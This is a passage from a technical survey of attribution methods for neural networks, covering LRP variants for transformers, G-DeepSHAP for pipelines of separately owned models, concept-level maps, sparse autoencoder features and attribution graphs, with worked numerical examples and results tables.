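| Gradient averaged over 50 noisy copies | 7.02 | 0.517 | 1.12 |
| LRP, gamma rule | 6.64 | 0.644 | 0.08 |
| AttnLRP | 6.43 | 0.644 | 0.10 |

AttnLRP was the most faithful here, by a small margin over the gamma rule, and took about a seventieth of KernelSHAP's time. However, small changes to the image altered its heatmaps more than the gamma rule's. In the same study, averaging over 50 transformed copies increased the running time of the study's own method from 0.10 to 4.93 seconds per image.

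AttnLRP also works on models that combine text with images or sound. In *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time*, Allouche and Keshet (2026) found that text tokens got most of the credit for such models' answers, and that the imbalance tended to be greatest when the answer was wrong. They then adjusted the keys and values during each answer to shift credit towards the image. On yes-or-no questions about which objects a photograph contains, this raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy from 79.8% to 87.9%.

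The improvement is good evidence that the total credit for the image tracks something the model uses, but weaker evidence that the credit for any single patch does.

### Small classifiers on frozen embeddings

To classify documents or images with a transformer, people usually freeze the weights of an existing one and train a small linear classifier on its embeddings, rather than train a transformer from scratch. The classifier's score can still be traced all the way back to the input, because the frozen transformer is the feature extractor.

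The classifier is linear, so its score is an exact sum of contributions from the entries of the embedding. If the embedding is the mean of the tokens' final vectors, the score is also an exact sum of contributions from the token positions. Suppose two tokens have the final vectors (3, 1) and (1, 5), whose mean is (2, 3), and the classifier's weights are (2, −1). The score is 4 − 3 = 1. The first position contributes (6 − 1)/2 = 2.5 and the second contributes (2 − 5)/2 = −1.5.

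Attention has mixed the tokens by the last layer, so part of the 2.5 may have come from the second word. The program therefore has to continue through every block to the initial embeddings, using one of the two treatments of attention, before it adds up each token's entries and colours the two words.

Many classifiers instead use a single summary position, such as the last token or a special token placed at the start. Tracing then starts with the whole score at that position, and the other tokens get credit only through attention. If a word is made of several tokens, its contribution is the sum of its tokens' contributions. For images, one can stop at the patches or apply the basic rule once more to reach the pixels, since the initial embedding of a patch is a weighted sum of its pixels.

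In *Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models*, Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026) applied this to models that read the gene activity of individual cells. Cell2Sentence lists a cell's most active genes in order and feeds the list to a language model, while scGPT has a token for each gene and its activity. The researchers froze the models and trained linear classifiers to recognise 4 types and 22 subtypes of blood cells, and 7 types of brain cells. The two datasets had about 61,000 cells each.

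They chose the redistribution rules for each architecture by measuring how well the resulting contributions ranked the genes. They altered genes in order of contribution, once starting with the highest and once with the lowest, and took the difference between the areas under the two score curves. A larger difference indicates a better ranking, and a random ranking gives about zero.

| Method | Cell2Sentence (Pythia-410M) | Cell2Sentence (Gemma2-2B) | scGPT (blood) |
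|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, attention fixed | 1.198 | 1.085 | 4.948 |
| AttnLRP | 1.283 | 0.945 | 5.140 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.160 | 0.068 | −1.576 |
| Gradient times input | −0.600 | −0.121 | 0.268 |
| Attention rollout | 0.017 | −0.002 | 0.885 |

They therefore held attention fixed for Gemma2, used AttnLRP for the other two models, and held the normalisation fixed in all three. The two LRP variants differ by at most 15%, with no error bars, so the choice between them may not hold up on other data. Both did far better than gradient times input, which did worse than random on the two language models. Integrated gradients was nearly as good as LRP on one model and worse than random on another, which is a strong reason to test methods on the model being studied.

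The attributions ranked known marker genes much higher than a ranking by activity did. For blood subtypes, they also matched known markers better when the classifier was right. But Cell2Sentence puts the most active genes first, and its contributions were concentrated at the start of the list. The researchers point out that this pattern alone can't show whether the model relied on a gene's biology or its position.

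A further experiment used simulated cells with 128 genes and known regulatory links to train a model that predicts the effect of disturbing one gene. Removing the input that specifies the disturbance cut the correlation between predicted and actual responses from 0.506 to 0.035. The changes in output agreed well with that input's computed contributions (rank correlation 0.814). Replacing AttnLRP with fixed attention in the upper part of the model hardly changed the ranking of genes.

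Contributions traced to the genes themselves were less informative about the simulated biology. They identified direct regulatory links somewhat better than chance, but did not show whether a link was activating or suppressing. An attribution can describe a model accurately even when the model has learned only part of the biology.

### Rules for basic operations, and what they cost

LXT, the software library for AttnLRP, requires an adapted copy of each model it supports. In December 2025, *Always Keep Your Promises* introduced DynamicLRP, a program that works operation by operation and doesn't require adapted copies.

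Software that computes gradients stores only the values required to do so. The derivative of a + b is 1 with respect to each term, so the software doesn't keep a and b, but LRP needs their sizes to divide the credit between them. DynamicLRP postpones this step, continues down the network until it reaches a stored value, recomputes a and b from it, and then divides the credit.

It had rules for 47 types of operation, which covered 31,440 of the 31,465 operations in 15 models, or 99.92%. The models included Llama, Whisper (a speech recogniser) and Mamba (which isn't a transformer). Of the 25 operations without a rule, 24 were in Mamba. Coverage means only that an operation has a rule, not that the rule is good.

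In question answering, where the model marks the answer in a passage, the token with the highest contribution was inside the marked answer in 97.5% of cases for RoBERTa-large and 98.6% for Flan-T5-large. This is a fairly easy test for a model like RoBERTa, because skip connections directly link each position's score to the token there.

The comparison on ViT-B/16 is more demanding. It used 1,000 images, though the collection they came from differs between the paper's text and its tables. Faithfulness here is the area between two deletion curves, and a larger area is better.

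| Method | Faithfulness | Images per second | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | −0.003 | 59.9 | 2.1 GB |
| Sampled Shapley values from gradients | 0.074 | 3.3 | 8.6 GB |
| Integrated gradients | 0.10 | not measurable | over 12 GB |
| AttnLRP | 1.46 | 6.0 | 0.96 GB |
| DynamicLRP | 1.46 | 9.7 | 1.6 GB |

DynamicLRP matched AttnLRP's faithfulness while passing contributions only through the final product in each attention layer and skipping the softmax. Tracing through the softmax therefore had no visible benefit on the images tested.

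Both LRP programs need one forward and one backward pass. Most of the memory they use holds intermediate values, which they must keep until the backward pass reaches them, so long texts and large models need more memory. Integrated gradients repeats both passes for every step along its path. A program can run out of memory if it handles many steps at once, but handling them one by one takes longer.

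### Lost and misplaced contributions

Most implementation mistakes produce no error message, and rescaling the heatmap for display hides them. The most common way to lose contributions is to leave some of the attention or normalisation at its ordinary gradient. For example, many libraries compute attention as a single fused operation, which leaves no separate weights for the code to hold fixed. *Playing the Network Backward* reports that using ordinary gradients through attention lowered the share of its method's attribution on the object from 0.711 to 0.624.

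The MLPs cause a similar error. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that early LRP programs for transformers had no rule for the MLPs' activation function. This would be harmless with ReLU, but many transformers use GELU, a smooth version of ReLU. At an input of 1, gradient times input passes on 129% of the unit's contribution, and at −1 it passes on −52%, which reverses the sign. Passing the contribution through unchanged avoids this error.

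Some of the credit also belongs to no token. Biases receive part of it, and Ali and colleagues suspect this is why their totals still differed slightly from the scores. Position vectors, which many transformers add to the embeddings to mark word order, also receive some. *Revisiting LRP* argues that existing methods ignore these vectors, and that this violates conservation and loses information about the role of position. Reporting such parts separately is safer than dropping them or spreading them over the words.

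Comparing the total with the score after each block will catch many of these errors if the program also counts what biases and constants absorb. It won't catch a rule that conserves the total but divides it badly. For additions, *Always Keep Your Promises* suggests sharing credit by absolute size. If a skip connection supplies 5 and the block supplies −4, their sum is 1, and a contribution of 1 splits into 0.56 for the skip connection and 0.44 for the block. This preserves the total but makes the block appear to support a result it opposed.

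## Explaining separately built models joined in series

A linear classifier on top of a frozen transformer still has a useful gradient, but many systems end in boosted decision trees. Each tree compares one feature at a time with a threshold until it reaches a leaf, which holds a number, and the model adds up the numbers from all the trees. The score changes only in jumps, so there is no useful gradient to pass back to the pixels.

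Such mixed series are common. A team may train trees on a neural network's features because trees do better on those features than on raw pixels. A bank's model may use a credit score from another company's model. Chen and colleagues developed G-DeepSHAP to explain such systems. It applies a suitable attribution method to each model and then combines the results.

### Joining the attributions

Let the extractor turn the input x into features z, and let the classifier turn z into the score f(z). A baseline x′ has the features z′. The method first divides the change in the score, f(z) − f(z′), among the features, which gives each one a contribution C(zⱼ). It then divides the change in each feature among the inputs. If Aᵢⱼ is the part of zⱼ − z′ⱼ credited to input i, then

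share(xᵢ → zⱼ) = Aᵢⱼ / (zⱼ − z′ⱼ)

C(xᵢ) = Σ share(xᵢ → zⱼ) · C(zⱼ), with the sum over all features j

The method is the usual backward recursion, applied to whole models instead of layers. For a longer series, it repeats the second step for each earlier model. If a feature has the same value in the input and the baseline, the formula would divide by zero, so the method sets that feature's shares to zero.

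Chen and colleagues use exact Shapley values for linear models, DeepLIFT's rescale rule for neural networks and TreeSHAP for trees. Other complete methods, such as integrated gradients, can replace these. With many baselines, a program runs the whole procedure against each one and averages the final contributions. It can't average earlier because the divisor zⱼ − z′ⱼ depends on the baseline.

The total is the same at every stage. Completeness for the classifier means that Σⱼ C(zⱼ) = f(z) − f(z′), and completeness for the extractor means that Σᵢ Aᵢⱼ = zⱼ − z′ⱼ for every feature j. Adding up the inputs' contributions therefore gives

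Σᵢ C(xᵢ) = Σⱼ [(Σᵢ Aᵢⱼ) / (zⱼ − z′ⱼ)] · C(zⱼ) = Σⱼ C(zⱼ) = f(z) − f(z′)

The same step applies to each earlier model in turn, which proves the result for a series of any length.

The published proof cancels the two factors but omits the case where a feature didn't change. Such a feature passes nothing down, so the total is preserved only if the feature's contribution was zero. The three methods that Chen and colleagues use all meet this condition, but a method that credits a feature for being correlated with others may not.

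### TreeSHAP

Trying every set of features takes time proportional to T·L·2ᴹ for T trees with up to L leaves and M features. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) introduced TreeSHAP, which reduces this to T·L·D², where D is the trees' maximum depth. As it moves down a tree, the algorithm tracks the proportion of feature sets of each size that would reach each leaf, so it doesn't have to list them. It explained a prediction from 1,000 trees of depth 10, with 100 features, in 0.08 seconds.

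That version has no single baseline. When a feature is missing, it follows both branches and weights them by how many training examples went each way. G-DeepSHAP needs a later version that compares the input with one baseline at a time. Nadel and Wettenstein (2025), in *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic*, give a short formula for this case. Suppose that an example reaches a certain leaf only if p features have their actual values and q others have their baseline values. If the leaf holds the number w, then

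each of the p features gets w · (p − 1)! · q! / (p + q)!

each of the q features gets −w · p! · (q − 1)! / (p + q)!

In their example, reaching a leaf worth 4 requires the person's actual age and the baseline's blood sugar, so age gets 2 and blood sugar gets −2. Adding each feature's amounts over all leaves gives its exact Shapley value.

Nadel and Wettenstein's program explained three million predictions against five million baselines in 16 seconds on a graphics processor, while the best earlier program took 44 minutes. G-DeepSHAP can't use this speed directly, because the program processes the baselines together and explaining models in series requires a separate result for each baseline.

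### An example of the approximation error

G-DeepSHAP gives exact Shapley values if every model in the series is linear. Otherwise it can be wrong even when the total is right. Take one feature and one tree:

h = max(0, x₁ + 2x₂ − 1)

score = 10 if h > 0.5, and 0 otherwise

At the input (1, 1), h is 2 and the score is 10. At the baseline (0, 0), h and the score are both 0. The tree has only one feature, so TreeSHAP gives h all 10 points. The rescale rule divides the change in h between the inputs in the ratio 1:2, which gives them 0.67 and 1.33. Each unit of h is worth 10/2 = 5 points, so the inputs contribute 3.33 and 6.67 points.

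The exact Shapley values are 0 for x₁ and 10 for x₂. Setting x₂ to 1 raises h to at least 1, which is enough for a score of 10 whatever x₁ is. Setting only x₁ to 1 leaves h at 0. So x₁ makes no difference, whichever input is set first.

| Method | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| G-DeepSHAP | 3.33 | 6.67 |
| Exact Shapley values for each model, joined in the same way | 2.50 | 7.50 |
| Exact Shapley values for the whole pipeline | 0 | 10 |

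The middle row shows that a better method of explaining the network wouldn't remove the error. Most of the error comes from assuming that every unit of h adds 5 points, when the tree's output depends only on whether h passes 0.5. Once x₂ has raised h to 1, the further increase from x₁ has no effect.

The smaller error, between the first two rows, comes from the rescale rule. The exact Shapley values of h are 0.5 and 1.5, not 0.67 and 1.33. This contradicts Sarpong and Commey's statement that DeepSHAP, the earlier single-network method that G-DeepSHAP extends, is exact for linear and ReLU layers with one fixed baseline. *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components* (2019), an early version of the G-DeepSHAP paper, also covers DeepLIFT's RevealCancel rule, which treats the positive and negative terms of a sum as separate groups. That rule can reduce the error in a network,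 but it doesn't here because both inputs raise h.

With trees, dividing by a small change in a feature can also produce attributions that are far too large. Suppose that one pixel raises a feature by 1 and another lowers it by 0.98, so the feature goes from 0.49 to 0.51 and crosses the tree's threshold. If the score rises by 10, dividing by the feature's change of 0.02 gives 500 points per unit of the feature. The pixels then get 500 and −490, whereas their exact Shapley values are 10 and 0. This happens because the tree's score jumps by the same amount however small the change that crosses the threshold. A ReLU network avoids the problem because a unit's contribution shrinks along with its value.

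Averaging over baselines reduces such errors but doesn't remove them. If (0, 1) is added as a second baseline in the first example, its score is already 10, so both contributions relative to it are zero. The average contributions over the two baselines are then 1.67 and 3.33, compared with exact values of 0 and 5.

### Handwritten digits and mislabelled weights

Chen and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They trained a convolutional network to recognise all ten digits, removed its output layer, and trained boosted trees to recognise zeros from the features produced by the remaining layers. The trees were 99.8% accurate.

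G-DeepSHAP was about ten times as fast as LIME, KernelSHAP and IME, which only need to run the pipeline on altered images. KernelSHAP, the fastest of the three, estimates Shapley values by fitting a weighted linear regression to sampled combinations of pixels. IME estimates them by sampling orders in which to switch pixels.

The researchers tested the attributions by replacing the 10% of pixels with the most positive contributions, which should lower the score, and separately the 10% with the most negative contributions, which should raise it. G-DeepSHAP did better than KernelSHAP and LIME and about as well as IME. Its heatmaps credited the ring of the zero and also the empty centre, which would have received no credit with a blank baseline.

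This supports G-DeepSHAP as a fast way to find influential pixels, but doesn't show that G-DeepSHAP's values are close to the exact ones. KernelSHAP did worse than IME even though both estimate the same quantity, so the comparison partly reflects how well each method's estimates had converged.

The last stage of a series can also be a formula, such as the loss. The researchers trained boosted trees to predict deaths from American health surveys of 1999–2008 and tested them on surveys from 2009–2014. In two of the later survey cycles, they deliberately recorded weight in pounds instead of kilograms. Attributions of the predictions hardly revealed the mistake, because they followed the same general pattern as in the training data. Attributions of the loss showed that weight was causing large errors for people who died. They didn't clearly show the mistake for people who survived, because the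 model treated higher weight as protective, so the inflated values made its correct predictions more confident.

G-DeepSHAP explained the loss about a hundred times as fast as the sampling methods. It was best at finding the inputs that reduced the loss and competitive at finding those that increased it.

### Explanations across institutions

Sampling the whole pipeline requires access to every model in it, which companies that sell credit scores are unlikely to grant. G-DeepSHAP avoids this because each owner can calculate the shares for its own model. Chen and colleagues describe the exchange as follows:

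1. The institutions agree on a set of people to use as baselines.
2. The bank divides its model's score among its own features and the scores it bought.
3. It sends each bought score's contribution to the company that produced the score.
4. The company divides that contribution among its own features and returns the result.

The bank has to send one number per baseline because the company's divisor changes with the baseline. The company can average over the baselines before it replies.

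The researchers simulated this with data on applicants for home equity loans. They used boosted trees to simulate the fraud score, a neural network for the credit score, and another set of boosted trees for the bank's model. The final model had an area under the ROC curve of 0.681, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, so it predicted repayment only moderately well. They explained 1,000 applications against 100 baselines.

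Explaining the bank's model alone showed that the fraud and credit scores were among the most important features, which would tell an applicant very little. Tracing them back showed that the fraud score relied heavily on the age of the applicant's oldest account, and the credit score on the time since the last missed payment. Oddly, a short time since a missed payment counted in the applicant's favour. A likely reason is that this dataset uses negative codes for people with no missed payments, which a model treats as very short times. Reporting the feature without explaining its coding would mislead the applicant.

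When the researchers replaced the five highest-ranked of the 22 original features, G-DeepSHAP was competitive with the best methods. It was several orders of magnitude faster than KernelSHAP and IME, and it was faster and much more accurate than LIME.

Even when the models stay private, the company learns how much its score affected each applicant, and the bank learns which of the company's data mattered. Earlier methods for institutions that train a model jointly reveal less. *Interpret Federated Learning with Shapley Values* (2019) treats all the partner's features as one combined feature and calculates a single contribution for it. *Achieving Transparency in Distributed Machine Learning with Explainable Data Collaboration* (2022) also proposes showing only the partner's total when one institution requests an explanation of its own features. In the loan example, the bank has this total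 before any exchange, because a bought score's contribution equals the sum of the contributions traced back from it, so the exchange is useful only if the applicant needs to know how the total divides among the company's features.

### Limits of the method

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that G-DeepSHAP is a biased estimate of the Shapley values and doesn't guarantee properties such as implementation invariance. It loses implementation invariance in the worked example if both inputs can only be 0 or 1. The pipeline then computes the same function as a single tree that outputs 10 when x₂ is 1, but TreeSHAP gives (0, 10) for that tree, while G-DeepSHAP gives (3.33, 6.67) for the pipeline.

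The researchers therefore recommend the method mainly for finding faults in models and suggesting scientific ideas to investigate. For high-stakes decisions, they say it may be better to run a method with guarantees until it converges, or to use a model that people can understand directly. Loan decisions, their main application, are high-stakes and so fall outside this recommendation. They defend using the method there by arguing that neither alternative is feasible when separate companies own the models. That is a reasonable argument for giving applicants an approximate explanation instead of none, but it doesn't justify presenting the explanation as exact.

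### Alternatives

The main alternatives need different access to the models and can give different answers for the worked example:

| Approach | What it needs | Result at (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| G-DeepSHAP | Each owner explains its own model | (3.33, 6.67) |
| Sampling the whole pipeline | Many runs of all the models together | (0, 10), if every order is covered |
| Turning the tree's jump into a steep slope | Gradients of the extractor and the replacement | (3.33, 6.67) |
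| Explaining only the extractor | The extractor | (0.67, 1.33), for h instead of the score |

Sampling the whole pipeline is the best choice when one organisation can run every model and there are few input features. An exact calculation is possible for a single disputed loan with 22 features, which has 2²² combinations, or about 4.2 million per baseline, but not for a handwritten digit with 784 pixels. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) describes a trade-off between flexible methods with random error and faster methods that work only for particular types of model. Taking more samples reduces random error but not G-DeepSHAP's bias. Someone who has to explain many predictions can use G-DeepSHAP for all of them and check a few by sampling.

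*Shapley Flow* (Wang, Wiens and Lundberg, 2020) keeps the intermediate stages without chaining separate approximations. It assigns credit to the connections in a graph of the system and requires the total to be the same across every cut that separates the inputs from the output. The method doesn't need gradients, so it can handle trees. In the worked example, it gives 10 to the connection from h to the tree, and 0 and 10 to the connections from the inputs to h. It still has to run the whole system many times, so it doesn't solve the problem of separate ownership.

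#### Replacing the trees

Another option is to replace the trees with a differentiable model and apply integrated gradients to the whole series. In the worked example, replacing the jump with a steep slope gives (3.33, 6.67) at any steepness, because the gradient of h is (1, 2) wherever h is above zero. G-DeepSHAP's answer therefore agrees with integrated gradients, a defensible path method, even though it is wrong as a Shapley value.

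Merrill, Ward and colleagues (2019), in *Generalized Integrated Gradients*, extend integrated gradients to functions with jumps, so no replacement is necessary. They say the method covers almost all machine learning models in use, but their proof requires each jump to occur at a fixed value of a single input. Trees that act on the raw inputs meet this condition, even if their output goes into a neural network. When a network feeds the trees, the jumps usually lie along slanted or curved surfaces in the input space, which the proof doesn't cover. For these, they suggest dividing each jump among the inputs according to the direction perpendicular to the surface, which again gives (3.33, 6.67) in the worked example. They also note that different smooth approximations of the same jump can divide the credit differently.

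Training a new differentiable classifier to imitate the trees is defensible if the two agree closely on inputs like the one being explained. If the new classifier is also as accurate as the trees, it would be simpler to use it for the decisions too. The explanation would then describe the model that makes the decisions.

#### Explaining only the extractor

In *Identifying Autism-Related Neurobiomarkers Using Hybrid Deep Learning Models*, Chen (2025) explained only the feature extractor, a convolutional network trained to recognise autism from brain scans of 1,112 people from 17 sites. After training the network, Chen replaced its output layer with a support vector machine trained on the extracted features. The support vector machine was 76% accurate at sites it hadn't seen.

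The heatmaps came from Grad-CAM, which weights each map in a late convolutional layer by the average gradient of the class score, adds up the weighted maps and removes negative values. The class score came from the discarded output layer. The study states that the heatmaps show what the network uses and "not the SVM decision boundary", but elsewhere it describes them as showing what the combined model relies on. The strongest signal followed the outer edge of the brain. According to the study, this may partly reflect how the scans were prepared, for example by removing the skull.

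This shortcut wasn't necessary. The support vector machine had a Gaussian kernel, which is differentiable, so integrated gradients could have run from its score back to the scan. Explaining only the extractor is a defensible way to study what the network learned to detect, but it is weak evidence about the final decision, because the new classifier may ignore features that the old output layer used, or count them in the opposite direction.

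Newer work on mixed pipelines also tends to give only a partial explanation. *From Latent Biomarkers to Clinical Rules* (2026) applies rules to the entries of an embedding of clinical data, then uses gradients to find which raw features drive the entries in a selected rule. It scores numeric features by |gradient| · |value|, which can't show whether a feature pushed the entry towards satisfying the rule or away from it. Gradients don't apply to categories such as blood type, so for those it uses attention weights, which have the weaknesses described earlier.

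*Obtaining Example-Based Explanations from Deep Neural Networks* (2025) gives a network's features to a classifier that bases its predictions on the most similar training examples. It explains a prediction by listing those examples with their weights, instead of tracing the prediction back to the input. This suits features that are hard to interpret, but it doesn't show which part of the input made the examples similar.

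## Following one feature at a time

A heatmap shows where the evidence lies but not which feature responded to it, because each pixel's contribution is a sum over all the features. The two-input network from the section on ReLU networks, with features h₁ = x₁ + x₂ and h₂ = 2x₁ − x₂ and score 2h₁ − h₂, shows what this sum can hide. The table lists the basic rule's contributions at the input (2, 1) by feature:

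| | x₁ | x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through h₁ | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Through h₂ | −4 | 1 | −3 |
| Ordinary heatmap | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The heatmap is blank at x₁, although x₁ raised both features more than x₂ did. It shows 3 at x₂ because x₂ both raised h₁, which supports the category, and lowered h₂, which counts against the category. A classifier with x₂ as its only feature and a weight of 3 would have the same heatmap.

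### Concept relevance propagation

Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, compute the rows of such a table separately. Their method runs LRP down to a chosen layer, sets the contributions of all but the selected units to zero, and then continues to the pixels. If S is the set of selected units, a unit u in the layer below gets

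C(u | S) = Σ share(u → v) · C(v), with the sum over the units v in S

The shares are the same as in an ordinary LRP pass, so the maps for all the units in a layer add up to the ordinary heatmap. If the rules conserve the total, the values in each map add up to that unit's contribution. Maps from different layers shouldn't be added, since each layer already accounts for the whole score.

In a convolutional network, S is usually one channel, the set of units that apply the same weights at different positions. Each channel takes one more backward pass. The result still depends on the redistribution rule. With the positive-only rule, h₂ in the small network would get no credit from the score, so its map would be blank.

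A map shows where a channel responds, but people also need to know what it detects. Researchers usually look at the images that activate the channel most. Achtibat and colleagues instead choose the images in which the channel contributes most to a given class, because a channel can be highly active without affecting the output. For example, some channels of the image classifier VGG-16 seemed to detect white strokes when the researchers chose images by activation. The images chosen by contribution showed that the network mainly used these channels to detect written characters.

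The researchers found these channels while examining a photograph of a safe with a watermark across it. They switched off the 20 channels that contributed most in the watermark's area, one after another. The network became less confident but still recognised the safe, so the watermark helped but wasn't decisive. They then searched for other classes that used one of these channels. It also responded to watermarks in pictures of whistles, mops, screws and can openers, but in other pictures it detected a puma's whiskers or a spider's web. Deleting the channel would remove the watermark shortcut but also damage legitimate recognition.

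Another experiment shows why activation isn't enough. Four channels responded to buttons and keys, and their activation maps for the same photograph looked partly alike, but they affected the classification differently. For a remote control, the two channels for round buttons contributed positively and the one for keyboard keys contributed negatively. For a laptop, the signs were almost reversed. The fourth channel mattered little for either class but was important for typewriters.

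### The user study

Achtibat and colleagues also tested whether the extra information helps people. They trained two classifiers, one of which learned to rely on a thick black border around the picture. People recruited online saw explanations of predictions on pictures with the border and said whether the border had affected the prediction. A separate group of 25 people saw each of the five explanation methods. The table gives the share of correct answers for three of the methods, where guessing would give 50%.

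| Explanation | Border mattered | Border didn't matter |
|---|---|---|
| Concept relevance propagation with example images | 89.1% | 72.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 52.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% |

The group that saw integrated gradients did no better than chance but reported the highest confidence, about 77%. The group that saw one map per feature gave its explanations the lowest clarity ratings.

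This is good evidence that separate maps and example images help people check for a known fault. It is weaker evidence that they help people find an unknown one, because the participants knew to look for the border. The study also tested the maps and examples together, so it can't show how much each helped.

### Hidden units that act together

Features often work in groups, and a separate map for each channel doesn't show which channels belong together. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, look for such groups in the contributions of hidden units. Their method, CODEC, has four steps:

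1. Choose a score. For image classifiers, they use the highest logit.
2. Apply integrated gradients to the units of a hidden layer instead of the pixels, and add up the results over all positions to get one number per channel.
3. Repeat this for many images, and find groups of channels, called modes, that tend to contribute together.
4. Map each mode back to the pixels by using only the gradients that pass through its channels.

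An activation measures only how strongly a unit responds to the input, while a contribution also accounts for how the later layers use that response. In the small network, h₁ and h₂ both equal 3, but they contribute 6 and −3. Activations are never negative after a ReLU, so they can't show on their own that a unit counts against a class.

Melander and colleagues measured channel activations and contributions in ResNet-50 on 50,000 photographs. In every layer they examined, fewer channels had large contributions than had large activations. In early layers, channels with large positive contributions at some positions tended to have large negative ones at others. This link weakened in deeper layers, where each channel's contributions tended more towards one sign.

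To find the modes, the researchers trained a small network to rebuild each image's list of positive channel contributions from a few reusable patterns. The modes accounted for about 85% of the variance and matched the image classes better than modes built from activations, especially in the middle layers. The comparison somewhat favours contributions, because a contribution to the highest logit already depends on which class the network chose.

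Interventions provide stronger evidence. When the researchers removed 2% of the channels, chosen from the two modes most closely tied to black widow spiders, the network mostly stopped recognising black widows but did about as well as before on other classes. When they kept only those channels, it could recognise black widows but little else. Across all 1,000 classes, the researchers could identify the necessary channels more reliably with modes built from contributions than with modes built from activations. Contributions also worked better in an image transformer, though removing channels was less effective there.

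The researchers traced two modes associated with violins back to the pixels. The resulting maps highlighted shiny wood and hands, in pictures from other classes as well. The researchers judged these maps by eye.

### Features learned by sparse autoencoders

CODEC and concept relevance propagation start from the network's own units. In language models, a single unit often responds to several unrelated things, probably because the model represents more concepts than it has units. Researchers therefore train a second network to find better features.

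A sparse autoencoder rewrites a layer's values a as a sum of many learned features, only a few of which are active for any one input:

a = Σ fᵢ · dᵢ + error

The number fᵢ is the strength of feature i, and dᵢ is a fixed list of numbers that describes the feature's direction. Training reduces the error while keeping most of the fᵢ at zero.

Since this is a sum, we can divide the score among the features. Suppose a = (3, 1) and the score is 2a₁ + a₂ = 7. One feature has strength 2 and direction (1, 0), and another has strength 1 and direction (0.8, 0.6). Together they give (2.8, 0.6), which leaves an error of (0.2, 0.4). The features contribute 4 and 2.2 to the score, and the error, which has no interpretation, contributes the remaining 0.8.

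A transcoder is similar to a sparse autoencoder, but it approximates what an MLP does to its input instead of reconstructing a layer's values (*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models*, 2026). The transcoder's features can replace the MLP in the trace, so the contributions don't have to pass through the MLP's own nonlinear units.

### Attribution graphs

A language model that predicts the next token is a classifier with one class per token. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) explain its prediction with an attribution graph, which shows how the input tokens activate features, how these features activate others, and how those in turn raise or lower the logit of the predicted token. They use cross-layer transcoders, in which each feature reads from one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of all later layers.

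For each prompt, they hold attention and normalisation fixed, as in the section on transformers. They replace the MLPs with transcoder features and add error terms that make up the difference, so that the output stays exactly the same. The connection from a source s to a feature t is then

edge(s → t) = aₛ · w(s → t)

Here aₛ is the source's activation, and w(s → t) is the effect of one unit of that activation on t's input. The edges into a feature add up to its input, so each step of the trace splits that input exactly among them.

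In one example, the model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph had paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote the first letters of those words, and from there to "DAG". When the researchers suppressed the features for one word, the features for its first letter weakened too.

In another example, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. The graph had one path for the last digit of the sum and others for its approximate size. When the researchers suppressed the feature for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the last place. But when they suppressed the feature for 9, the model answered 91, although adding 6 and 6 in the last place would give 92.

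#### How much the errors account for

The trace stops when it reaches an error term, because error terms have no incoming edges. Suppose features supply 80% of the influence on the output and errors supply the other 20%. If tokens supply 75% of the influence on those features and errors supply the rest, then tokens account for 0.80 · 0.75 = 60% of the output and errors account for 40%.

Ameisen and colleagues report two such measures. The replacement score is the share that can be traced all the way to the tokens, and the completeness score gives partial credit for each step that doesn't start at an error. The table shows both for one prompt, with ten million features in each case.

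| Features | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Separate transcoder for each layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

Even with the better transcoder, about two fifths of the influence came from errors. Both scores use the size of the edges and ignore their signs, so they measure how much of the computation the graph covers but not whether that part supported the answer.

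Without the error terms, the largest transcoder for an 18-layer model led to the same next token as the original model on only half of the test prompts, which excluded prompts where the original was wrong or more than 80% confident. Transcoders do worse on unusual text. In a request for malicious code with scrambled spelling and capitals, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were errors, and the researchers couldn't trace the model's refusal back to those words.

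#### What fixed attention leaves out

Fixing the attention weights can remove the most interesting step. When Claude 3.5 Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph led from the answer "B" to a feature that marks text following "(b)". It didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because the model used attention to select the right option. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to explain attention weights by interactions between features and added this information to the graphs.

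Other researchers can build such graphs. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) released software for models with public weights, and *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* applied the method to Gemma-3-4b-it, which accepts images as well as text.

### Relevance patching

An attribution to hidden units can be compared with the results of activation patching. One runs the model on two similar prompts, copies one component's value from the second run into the first, and measures how the score changes. This shows the component's effect directly but requires a separate run for each component.

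Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once by multiplying the change in each component's value by the gradient of the score. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) introduces relevance patching, which replaces the gradient with the LRP coefficient, the component's contribution divided by its value. Relevance patching takes no more passes through the model than attribution patching.

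The activation function GELU, for which LRP uses the ratio of output to input instead of the slope, shows how the two estimates differ.

| Change in GELU's input | Actual change in output | Attribution patching | RelP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 0 | −0.84 | −1.08 | −0.84 |
| −1 to 0 | +0.16 | −0.08 | +0.16 |
| 1 to 2 | +1.11 | +1.08 | +0.84 |

RelP is exact when the new value is zero, but the gradient is closer for the change from 1 to 2. The evidence for RelP's advantage therefore has to come from tests on real models.

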